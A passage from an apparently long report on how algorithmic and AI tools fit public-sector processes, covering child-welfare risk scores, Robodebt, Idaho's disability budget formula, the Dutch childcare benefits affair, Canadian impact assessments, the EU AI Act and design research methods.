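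This finding and the seemingly opposite one from Rittenhouse and colleagues could both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. If both are right, workers and tool together produced a smaller gap than either would have alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide by itself. That comparison is still useful to any agency considering removing its staff from the decision.

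### Tools used during investigations

The tools discussed so far help staff decide which reports to investigate. Others are used later, when an investigator decides whether abuse or neglect took place. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states that adopted tools for this later stage between 2016 and 2019.

In 116 of these counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that an agency will again confirm maltreatment of the same child within a year. As in Allegheny, a high score starts a procedure. If the chance is above 50%, the caseworker commonly has to go through the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviews the file independently.

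Eiermann took about a million investigations and matched those from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. Each pair came from the same county and involved children of the same race and gender, with the same type of allegation and a similar history. After adoption, agencies confirmed maltreatment 0.8 percentage points less often. Nationally, they confirm it in about a fifth of investigations, so this is a relative fall of roughly 4%. The rate fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, while the change for white children could have been due to chance.

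Confirmations rose by 2.1 points for the 10% of children at highest risk. These children were more likely to come from families on public assistance, so agencies confirmed maltreatment less often among racial minorities and more often among some of the poorest families. Eiermann estimated the risk levels from other data because the scores were proprietary, so the 10% at highest risk may not be the same children whom the tools flagged.

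Eckerd's tool is meant to prevent repeated maltreatment, but Eiermann found no sign that it did. Further confirmations within a year rose by 1.3 points. Eiermann advises caution about treating this rise as an effect of the tools. The rise could partly reflect closer monitoring of families rather than more harm to children.

The results also varied between counties, and Eiermann couldn't explain why. Population, workload, poverty and funding made no clear difference. Eiermann suggests that offices may have built the scores into their work differently, and lists nine possible responses to a score. Three of them would leave decisions unchanged: ignoring the score, acknowledging it only as a formality, and citing it to justify a decision the caseworker has already made. An official record might look the same in all three cases.

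The study can't show whether a tool works better at an earlier or later stage, because it leaves out tools used in screening. Comparing it with Allegheny doesn't help much, because the laws differed and the scores informed different decisions. Allegheny's score influenced who entered the system, while Eckerd's affected how closely staff looked at families already in it. In both places, racial gaps narrowed and action increased for the children at highest risk. The stage may matter less than what a high score requires staff to do. Eiermann also excluded counties that never adopted a tool, judging that they differed in too many other ways, so other changes around the adoption date could have affected the results.

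### A warning without extra help

A tool can also reach the right staff at the right time and change little because they have no help to offer. Since the 2012–13 school year, Wisconsin has used a statewide system that predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating from high school. The state gives the predictions to schools and leaves them to find ways to help.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated almost a decade of data from a system that warns schools which pupils are at risk of not graduating. The system was good at ranking pupils by risk. To test whether its warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between risk labels. These pupils have nearly the same predicted risk, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at a cut-off would probably come from the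 label. The researchers estimated that the system might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no benefit.

Something like this is to be expected from the prediction-access ratio, since better predictions achieve little when there is hardly any help to distribute. A teacher who already knows that a pupil is failing and often absent may learn nothing from a high-risk label. If the school has no tutor or counsellor available, even a surprising label won't help the pupil.

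The same research found little need for individual predictions, because much of the risk depended on a pupil's school and district. Suppose 30% of pupils at one school won't graduate, compared with 3% at another. A tutor who works with ten randomly chosen pupils at the first school will reach about three who need help. Struggling pupils at the second school would lose out, which some parents would consider unfair.

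The study is good evidence that a statewide system can predict accurately for years without producing a clear benefit. It doesn't prove that more support would have worked, because it didn't compare schools that received extra money with schools that didn't.

### Why some effects last and others fade

Effects seem to have lasted best where a high score led to a step that staff had to take. In Allegheny, racial gaps widened again for reports in general but not for those most likely to trigger the default. Teams in the morning-and-afternoon county could look at the score and carry on as before, and they may increasingly have done so. Lipsky's theory would predict this, because busy staff have little reason to change their routines for a number with no consequences. A default changes the routine by requiring the supervisor to make an exception to close a high-scoring report.

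This favours changing the tool and the process together, but the default may not be why the effect lasted. Scores of 18 to 20 are also the most alarming, and screeners might have kept responding to them without any rule. Researchers could test this by comparing families who scored 17 with families who scored 18, because their risks are similar but only a score of 18 can trigger the default. Haim and Vaithianathan made a similar comparison for the colours on the screen in the county they studied, where no rule applied. Teams sent more reports forward when the category changed from orange to red, but most other colour changes had no clear effect. The colour red may therefore have had some influence by itself.

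Some of the fading may have causes other than routines. Models become less accurate as families and reporting habits change, and Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that this could have happened after the pandemic. An agency can check by testing whether the score still predicts removals as well as it did at launch. Allegheny updated its model several times, so changes in its results could also come from those updates. If an agency launches a tool after a few unusually bad months, its results will probably improve at first and then slip back, even if the tool has no effect.

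To find out whether staff have ignored a score or learned from it, an agency could hide the score in a few randomly chosen weeks each year and compare decisions in those weeks with decisions from before the launch. If the two look alike, staff haven't learned much from the tool. If decisions in the hidden weeks have moved towards what the score would have recommended, staff probably have learned from it. This would cost little, although an agency that relies on a default to catch dangerous cases might reasonably refuse to switch it off.

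## What court rulings, inquiries and official records show about legal duties

A tool can improve an agency's results and still lead it to make unlawful decisions. Officials have duties that outcome measures such as hospital visits and repeat reports don't capture. For example, someone may have a right to an explanation even when the decision was correct. Evidence about these duties comes mainly from court rulings, public inquiries and the records that governments publish about their own systems. Judges and inquiries can force agencies to hand over documents that researchers rarely see, so they often establish in detail what went wrong. But they mostly examine failures, so they can't show how common failures are.

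The law varies between countries, but an official who decides someone's case usually has to do five things, and a tool has to leave room for all of them:

1. Apply the test in the law. The American child-protection scores couldn't do this for staff, because they left out the current allegation.
2. Consider the individual case. If the official may make exceptions, the process has to let the official notice when one is needed.
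3. Hear the person. People need a realistic chance to respond before the agency takes something away from them.
4. Give reasons. These should be specific enough for the person to know what to dispute.
5. Correct errors. Someone needs the power to change a wrong decision, and the agency should then look for other cases with the same mistake.

### A year's income and a fortnight's benefit

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, failed at all five. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran in several versions until late 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated it, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's report. Robodebt used data-matching software rather than a predictive model. The software compared the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services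 with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If nobody explained the difference, the system could raise a debt automatically.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn nothing. But employers often gave the tax office only a total for the financial year, and the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

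Suppose Ana earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and correctly declares that she has no income. The software divides A$13,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, which gives an income of A$500 a fortnight.

| Income per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
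| Actual | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged | A$500 | A$500 |

To see what this costs her, take a simplified benefit rule under which Ana may earn A$150 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Her supposed overpayment is:

(500 − 150) × 0.50 × 13 = A$2,275

With the 10% penalty that the scheme added, Ana gets a bill for A$2,502.50, although she followed the rules and owes nothing.

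Real cases looked much like this. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students often worked and studied in the same tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end robodebt's income averaging, had worked for six months and then studied.

The software did its arithmetic correctly, but an annual total doesn't contain the information the law requires. More sophisticated processing of that total wouldn't have helped, though a set of payslips would have.

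Staff used averaging before Robodebt, but according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the commission found that they did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information to support the result. The benefits agency also used a similar practice called income apportionment, which spread earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when the person had earned them. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that the agency did this in cases where the law didn't allow it. Designers who studied the office's routines would have found both practices and might have automated them in good faith. Fitting a tool to what staff already do can therefore spread a legal mistake to many more people.

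### The checks that Robodebt removed

The department had matched benefit records with tax records for years. Robodebt changed what happened after the computer found a discrepancy.

| Step | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, where a large overpayment was most likely | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Checking the file | A compliance officer looked for an explanation | Software compared the income figures |
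| Hearing the person | The officer contacted them about the discrepancy | A letter sent them to a website |
| Getting evidence | The officer could require pay details from the employer | The person had to find the evidence |
| Averaging | Occasional, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the department didn't receive and accept other details |

At the old pace, staff would have needed 43 years to review all 866,857 cases. The department could have selected the cases most likely to involve overpayments or hired many more staff. But its promised savings depended on keeping people out of the process, so it removed the checks. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it never achieved the savings.

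Recipients now had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online.

The department argued that it used averages only as a last resort, when people hadn't supplied better information. But failing to answer a letter is poor evidence of undeclared income. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the department's contact details could be years out of date. Even when people answered and confirmed that the annual total was correct, the system averaged it and raised a debt, without having warned them that it would. By late January 2017 the department had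 raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices didn't explain how it had calculated the debts.

Some recipients had been overpaid, and a mismatch with tax records was a sensible reason to look at a file. If staff had investigated each mismatch, similar software could have helped them make decisions. Even then, the department would have needed to settle whether it could lawfully use the data. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the commission's view that there was "a serious question" about whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully.

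The government had several chances to correct the error. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. Members of the appeals tribunal later cancelled debts because an average couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's instructions in those cases but kept averaging other people's income.

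The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that four other people whom the royal commission had referred to it, including a former minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

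According to Amato's legal submissions, published by Victoria Legal Aid, the department had the power to ask her employer what she had earned each fortnight, but did so only after she went to court. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared in her case that averaged income couldn't establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

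### A budget formula in Idaho

A tool can take account of each person's needs and still deny people a fair procedure. Idaho pays for care at home or in the community for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in institutions, and each has an annual care budget. When the state cut some of these budgets in 2011, the people affected sued in K.W. v. Armstrong.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set the budgets. An assessor visited each person, filled in a form about their needs and entered the answers into a computer. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which came to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

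The state calculated these amounts from past records, but only 733 of the 3,512 it started with, about a fifth, went into the formula. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong and lost more to unmatched identity numbers and missing information. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The state argued that 733 was still a large enough sample. But a large sample doesn't help much if some kinds of record are more likely to go missing, and one region was substantially underrepresented.

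A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants, or around 540 people, might need more than the formula gave them. That could be tolerable if the agency reliably found and fixed those budgets. Idaho once let participants ask for a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. That share may not apply to budgets in general, since people with unusually low budgets may have been more likely to ask. Still, reconsideration was evidently correcting many budgets when the state abolished it.

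People who appealed afterwards started with an informal review by a programme manager, who could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it. The notices also made it very hard to tell why a budget had fallen. Someone who needed help with eating might not know whether the assessor had recorded that need wrongly, the formula had undervalued it or an unrelated answer had caused the cut. Each cause would require a different argument on appeal.

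The court ruled that the unreliable formula and the inadequate notices violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. It also ruled that the state had to find a suitable person to help each participant before it reviewed and confirmed a cut. The court didn't forbid the state to use a formula, and Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new one. According to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the state also agreed to write clearer notices, define what participants had to show to get a higher budget, and let them copy their assessment records.

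Idaho chose a new assessment whose publisher kept the user's manual secret, so people couldn't check whether an assessor had scored them properly. In 2023 the court ruled that Idaho must either let participants get such information or find a tool whose publisher didn't withhold it (Idaho Business Review, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). Twenty other states and the District of Columbia were already using the same assessment. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, which had to start again.

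The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing its deadline by almost three years. The judge thought it was a close call because Idaho had made serious efforts and had been willing to share the manual. But the state had delayed the launch without asking the court, partly to avoid running two assessments at the same time. In September 2025 it was still choosing a replacement, and the old formula was still in use nine years after the ruling against it. Participants had some protection because those whose budgets had been higher under an earlier system could return to the higher amounts.

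Idaho could have avoided some of this by asking the publisher, before choosing the assessment, whether participants could read the manual. An agency can't lawfully use a tool to cut someone's care if a contract prevents the agency from explaining the cut, even if the tool suits its forms, staff and budget.

### When the process itself is unjust

Robodebt and the Idaho formula were unlawful, so people who want tools to fit the process around them can say that neither tool fitted the process the law required. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is harder for them to answer, because the courts allowed the process for years while it ruined families. That harm is more serious than the one Hammer raised, which was that designers may preserve a wasteful process.

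Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A family that received €9,000 and had no receipt for €300 of its own share could have to repay all €9,000. The authority also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

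A risk model scored each application, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority later found that using this input was unlawful.

Apart from that input, the model could have scored well on process fit. It used the authority's own records, gave staff no more files than they had time to open, delivered the list before they began their checks and left the decision to them. Making it more accurate could have made things worse. Suppose officials can check 1,000 families. If they choose at random, they find 100 with a small gap in their paperwork, while a good model might find 300. If each of those families loses a whole year's benefit, the model does three times as much damage as random checks. If the authority reclaims only the unproven part, the same model does little harm and might be useful.

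*Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026) puts too much of the blame on the software when it describes parents as "falsely accused of fraud by a public algorithmic system". Officials also found families by investigating whole childcare agencies, and people made the rule on repayment. Removing the model would have spared some parents, but the authority would still have ruined others. The affair does support the paper's wider conclusion that a design process without a basis in democracy and the rule of law will produce systems through which governments use power arbitrarily.

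### Should fit include legal rights?

One could reply that fit must include compliance with the law, which the definition of process fit already partly requires. That would exclude Robodebt, because its annual income figures couldn't show what people earned each fortnight. It would also exclude Idaho's secret manual and the Dutch use of nationality as an input.

The definition doesn't clearly exclude the rest of the Dutch model. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, when it reversed its position. In 2015, a lawyer could have told a designer that the rule was valid. The definition would have excluded the model at that time only if it covered rights the courts weren't yet protecting, such as a right not to be penalized out of all proportion to the mistake.

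Defenders of fit could widen the definition so that a tool fits only when the process around it is fair. Good fit would then be desirable by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Researchers would also have to agree on what justice requires before they could score a tool's fit ahead of a trial.

It seems better to keep the narrow definition and first ask, as a separate question, whether the process is lawful and fair enough that anyone should help it work more smoothly. If it isn't, the agency should change the process or build nothing. If it is, the designers can then ask how closely the tool should match it. A tool must stay within the limits set by legal duties, but how closely it matches staff routines can vary.

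This answer concedes most of the objection about unjust processes. Fitting a tool to a process is valuable only when the process passes the first test, and the idea of fit doesn't help anyone apply that test. Software designers have no special authority to apply it either. Legislators, courts and the people affected have better claims to that authority, although legislators and courts got it wrong for years in the Dutch affair.

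Australian government lawyers correctly questioned whether Robodebt was lawful before it began, but this didn't stop the scheme because officials found ways around their doubts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that proposals to cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving a body the power to audit them.

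### What Canada's public records leave out

Canada publishes a good deal about its automated systems. Federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and sets the safeguards it needs. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) examined the assessment for a system that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad.

The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find straightforward applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. Officers don't see the system's rules or analysis, so a poor rating can't directly bias their decisions. Outside reviewers suggested more complex models, but the immigration department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. On paper, the designers thought carefully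 about the duty to consider each case.

The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only 9 of its 65 risk questions call for a long answer. Das and colleagues found little information about which facts the system uses, how it defines a complex case or how sorting affects waiting times. The assessment mentions bias tests, but many of the supporting documents aren't public. It also includes little about how nationality or wealth might affect the results.

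The missing information on waiting times matters most for judging whether the tool fits the process around it. Suppose the tool settles eligibility for 40 of every 100 applicants. If officers spend the time saved on the other 60, everyone could get an answer sooner. If the department cuts staff instead, those 60 may wait as long as before, or longer. The tool could pass the same legal checks in both cases.

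The researchers compared the assessment with Reddit posts in which applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and how much money they needed to show. One person said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents there for the birth, but feared a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Others compared waiting times, which one said had risen from around 210 days to over 390.

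These posts show that an explainable model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation for the applicant. They are weak evidence about the system itself. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were in the groups that the researchers linked to this kind of visa, unhappy people are probably more likely to post, and no applicant could tell whether the sorting had affected their case. The system can't refuse anyone, so the vague refusal letters came from the officers' part of the process. Officers could give better reasons without any change to the software.

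Canada's federal AI register, published in November 2025, covers much more but in less detail. *Bureaucratic Silences*, the study of the register from the first section, analysed its 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output. One border tool searches 28 banks of personal information and flags travellers, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a compulsory check, and so can't judge whether the tool lets officers consider individual circumstances.

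Some tools aren't in the register, at least under a name the public would recognise. Chinook, which condenses visa applications into simplified views for officers, has been in use since 2018. Immigration lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals by officers who haven't read the whole file. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. New York's argument over spreadsheets mattered because an officer who reads only a summary may miss the document that answers the objection, whatever software produced it.

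The two Canadian studies share several authors, including Shion Guha, who helped develop the ADMAPS framework. Both studies looked for discretion, training and uncertainty because the framework includes them, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also examined documents rather than offices, and staff may have received plenty of training that a register entry doesn't mention. The records are good evidence of what an outsider can find out, and they suggest that an outsider usually can't tell how well a Canadian government tool fits the work around it.

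### What the EU AI Act asks of public bodies

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Many uses in policing, migration, education and employment also count as high-risk.

An agency using such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. A caseworker who has two minutes for each file, or needs a manager's permission to disagree with the score, may not meet this requirement. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation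 of the system's role in it.

Public bodies generally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use it, and how often and for how long
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

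Under the first item, agencies must describe the process around the tool, which is also the first step in judging whether the tool fits that process. A description of the Dutch process that included the repayment rule would have made it easier to see what a high score could lead to. But the Act doesn't require the agency to show that the process is fair, so an agency can describe an unjust rule accurately and keep applying it.

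The Act also probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's method of dividing an annual income by 26, because its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It is less clear whether the Act would cover Idaho's formula, because statistical software helped set the dollar amounts. Ordinary administrative law and data protection law still apply to both kinds of tool.

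Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on oversight and rights assessment would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Agencies therefore need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date. Under the original text, public authorities had until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they were already using into compliance. A tool bought today could easily still be in use then, so it makes sense to ask now whether staff will be able to oversee it and explain its results.

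## Design research: methods for fitting tools to public work

Designers who want a good fit describe the process around a tool well before the AI Act would require it, while the project is still cheap to change or abandon. A careful project then has roughly six steps:

1. Map the life of a case, using interviews, observation and old case records.
2. Find a decision or task where staff need help.
3. Check that the necessary data, capacity and legal authority exist at that point.
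4. Build a prototype with staff and the people the tool will affect.
5. Run the tool silently, so that it produces output nobody acts on.
6. Introduce the tool and keep checking how it works.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and nobody seems to have compared the whole sequence with a quicker way of designing. Their evidence mainly covers what staff need and whether they can use a tool, and seldom what happened to the public afterwards.

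### Mapping the life of a case

A process map shows each step from first contact to closure, who takes it and what they know at the time. The Swedish workshops on safety alarms showed that staff can leave important work off such a map because they don't think of it as a step. Case records can fill some of the gaps.

Moon and colleagues used records this way at the Canadian child-welfare agency from the first section. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long. Half of its 720 closed cases ended within about 232 days, but the longest quarter took between 388 and 840 days. Caseworkers write notes throughout a case and formally review the family's Service Plan every six months. One of the researchers read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and marked whether each concerned an activity in the family's plan.

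In most cases, about half of the notes related to the plan from start to finish. In the longest cases, the share fell in the later stages because new problems had made the plan outdated. For example, a plan might call for a child and parent to spend time together, but the parent might then be put under house arrest. New plans raised the share only briefly.

Based on the map, caseworkers may therefore need help deciding when to rewrite the plan. The agency's own staff suggested that a language model could detect when the notes start to diverge from the plan and prompt the caseworker to revisit it. A simpler remedy would be to review plans every three months once a case has lasted a year. The notes don't show whether these families needed more help or the agency should have closed their cases sooner, and they contain only what caseworkers chose to write down.

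### A tool for notes that didn't exist

A pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, shows what can happen when designers skip the early steps. The centre's occupational therapists jot down "scratch notes" during a session and later turn them into a formal note with fixed headings, a task that seems well suited to a language model. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians, ten of whom had tried two tools for three weeks each. One tool was Microsoft's Copilot, and the other was a smaller model that the technical team had trained on thousands of the centre's finished notes, paired with synthetic scratch notes.

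Real scratch notes varied far more than the designers had assumed. Therapists at the centre often wrote detailed ones, but those who spent the day in school classrooms might write a few words or rely on memory. Some clinicians wrote a second, neater set of notes just for the tool. Others typed something so close to the finished note that the model did little more than rearrange it. One therapist gave up on the tool for between half and three-quarters of notes. The models also made mistakes, such as changing a note that a child "was anxious" to "has anxiety", which is a diagnosis.

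Many clinicians said writing the formal note wasn't what took up their time. A single interaction could require a pre-assessment form, a formal note and a consent form, all containing much the same information, and the new records system involved a lot of repetitive clicking. A process map would have shown this duplication, and the centre might have saved more time by merging the forms.

The study didn't measure time, so the clinicians could be wrong about the bottleneck. The custom model was also small, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a better model wouldn't help when therapists hadn't written any notes. The designers could have discovered this problem in an afternoon by asking ten therapists for their scratch notes from the previous week. Software that records speech doesn't need notes, but using it in a classroom raises privacy concerns because it also records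 other children.

### Deciding whether to build anything

The third step should include deciding whether the project goes ahead, as well as checking the data. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) write that most toolkits for responsible AI are designed for use after that decision has been made. They spent eight months designing an alternative with 32 people, including agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates, from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups.

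The guidebook contains 132 questions for these groups to discuss together. They cover the tool's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and how the agency would govern it. For a tool that recommends foster homes, a team might ask how many specialist homes are vacant in a typical month. In Daniel's county, the answer could be reason enough to end the project. The team might also ask who records the vacancies and whether a caseworker may choose a different level of care.

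The participants said these were important questions that their agencies weren't deliberately discussing. This is good evidence of a need, but the study didn't test whether the guidebook leads to better decisions. The agencies planned to pilot it, and the guidebook's website describes the first version as a work in progress. A useful test would be to give the guidebook to a random half of the teams proposing AI projects, then compare how many projects each half dropped and how the rest turned out.

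Kawakami and colleagues argue that many public-sector AI projects fail because of choices made at the start. Their examples include Michigan's fraud-detection system, which the state used for over two years before realising that more than 90% of its flags were false. This is plausible, but to be confident we would also need to know how successful projects began. It's also hard to agree on which projects failed. They count Allegheny County's screening tool among the failures because of reported bias, but Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that racial gaps in investigations had narrowed.

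CDT's *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for American agencies, recommends a shorter process. An agency starts with its most important problems, thinks of several solutions, checks whether AI is a viable one, and then compares the alternatives. It also explains its decision to the public. Starting with the problem lets the agency compare the AI proposal with other solutions, such as merging KidsAbility's forms.

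Either process could become another form that staff fill out after the real decision has been made, as happened with the permanency tool in Milwaukee. A caseworker who finds a fatal flaw may also have to report it to a director who has already announced the project. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) therefore recommends that toolkits help staff make their case to leaders and ask for the time and resources they need.

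### Designing with staff and the public

Once a project passes these checks, designers need to decide what kind of help the tool should give. Saxena and colleagues offer guidelines based on their work in Milwaukee:

- Build on a family's strengths as well as its risks. A tool could track whether a grandmother has started to help with childcare, for instance.
- Support caseworkers' judgement, using theories that they already apply in practice.
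- Align the tool with the agency's resources, training and rules.
- Choose outcomes that both caseworkers and managers trust.

These guidelines are sensible, but the researchers drew them from the same four tools they used to illustrate them. Nobody has shown that a new tool built to them does better than one built without them. The second and third guidelines can also conflict, because an agency's rules may prevent caseworkers from using their judgement.

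In participatory design, the people who will use a tool or live with its effects help design it. They might sketch screens, discuss invented cases or try an early version. California used a related approach for five generative AI projects. Teams built prototypes in a closed test environment, called a sandbox. The Office of Data and Innovation's *ODI Innovation Playbook* (2025) describes training people in each department to interview staff about the prototypes. A prototype gives staff something specific to react to, which matters because the Danish caseworkers' votes on imaginary software were a poor guide to their actual work.

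Moon and colleagues argue that short workshops are often "extractive", since researchers leave with findings while the agency changes little. They favour long partnerships that begin with a problem the agency cares about. Such partnerships probably produce more useful tools, but they also let the agency choose the problem, and a family might have chosen a different one, such as how long caseworkers take to return calls.

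Members of the public also disagree about what a tool should do. Foster parents may want a placement tool to give weight to a stable home, while birth parents may want it to give weight to regular visits. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) proposes bringing several such groups into the design process to deliberate over their disagreements, instead of averaging their preferences. The groups might still disagree, but designers would learn which choices are political and need a decision from someone accountable.

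Participants may also ask for something designers can't provide. Saxena and colleagues cite workshops on child-welfare algorithms where families and frontline workers expressed distrust that no technical fix could remove unless policy also changed. For example, a clearer screen won't reassure a mother who fears that asking for help will count against her.

### Who controls the design

Inviting people to a workshop achieves little if someone else makes the important choices. In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) studied who makes those choices in Dutch public bodies. They observed ten meetings of a consortium of municipalities, provinces and national agencies, then interviewed four of its project leaders.

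In principle, the department that will use the tool decides what it is for, the IT department builds it, and compliance staff check that it follows the rules. In practice, the first department depends on IT staff to say what is possible, so IT staff end up leading. Often an outside company builds the tool and controls the technical design, and one interviewee described the government's attitude as "we outsource what we can outsource".

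The researchers found that these design processes concentrated on the software and neglected the values and laws it was supposed to serve. Whether anyone considered how the software would interact with people and rules depended on who was involved. Projects also moved from request to delivery with little opportunity to change the original aim. A team that discovers halfway through that it has chosen the wrong decision to support, as KidsAbility arguably did, will find it hard to start again.

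Four interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are. The consortium was also working on ways to control public algorithms, so its members were probably more aware of such problems than most, and ordinary projects may well be worse.

In the dissertation discussed in the previous section, Nouws later proposed four remedies: someone responsible for the whole system, a specification that covers people and rules as well as software, time for reflection and learning, and checks and balances. Nouws evaluated them in a simulation, with questionnaires before and after. A simulation can show whether officials understand the remedies and find them workable, but deadlines and contracts make the remedies harder to apply in real projects.

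Nouws also argues that civil servants underestimate their influence because they don't think of themselves as designers. Suppose a benefits manager decides to stop payments on every flagged claim until someone has checked it. The manager has written no code, but this decision may affect claimants more than anything the vendor does.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool processes real cases but staff don't see the results. Designers can find out whether the data arrive in time, how many cases the tool would flag each week and how often it is wrong. A bad result harms nobody, but designers learn nothing about how staff would react.

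Testing a tool on closed cases is easier and gives some of the same information. Moon and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, a small language model that can run on an agency's own computers. They asked it whether each note showed progress on an activity in the plan, then compared its answers with the researcher's.

| Length of case | Agreement with researcher | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
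|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 38% | 13% |

The model's errors would have hidden the pattern the agency needed to see, though 73% agreement may sound tolerable for a tool that only prompts a caseworker to take another look. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of notes in the shortest cases were relevant to the plan, compared with 45% in the longest. The model's figures would have been 58% and 60%, so a manager relying on it would have concluded that the longest cases were keeping to their plans slightly better than the shortest.

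Some of the errors are fixable. The researchers had removed names to protect privacy, so the model couldn't always identify which parent a note was about. It also couldn't interpret local abbreviations for hospitals and services. A live tool could include the names and a glossary, and newer models are much better at interpreting notes like these.

Other errors came from people disagreeing about what counted as progress. One plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on custody. The caseworker reluctantly mediated between them to arrange visits. Managers might not count this as progress because mediation isn't part of a caseworker's job, while a caseworker might count it because it built trust with the family. The agency would have to settle this before anyone could say whether the model was right.

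### What AI note-taking saves

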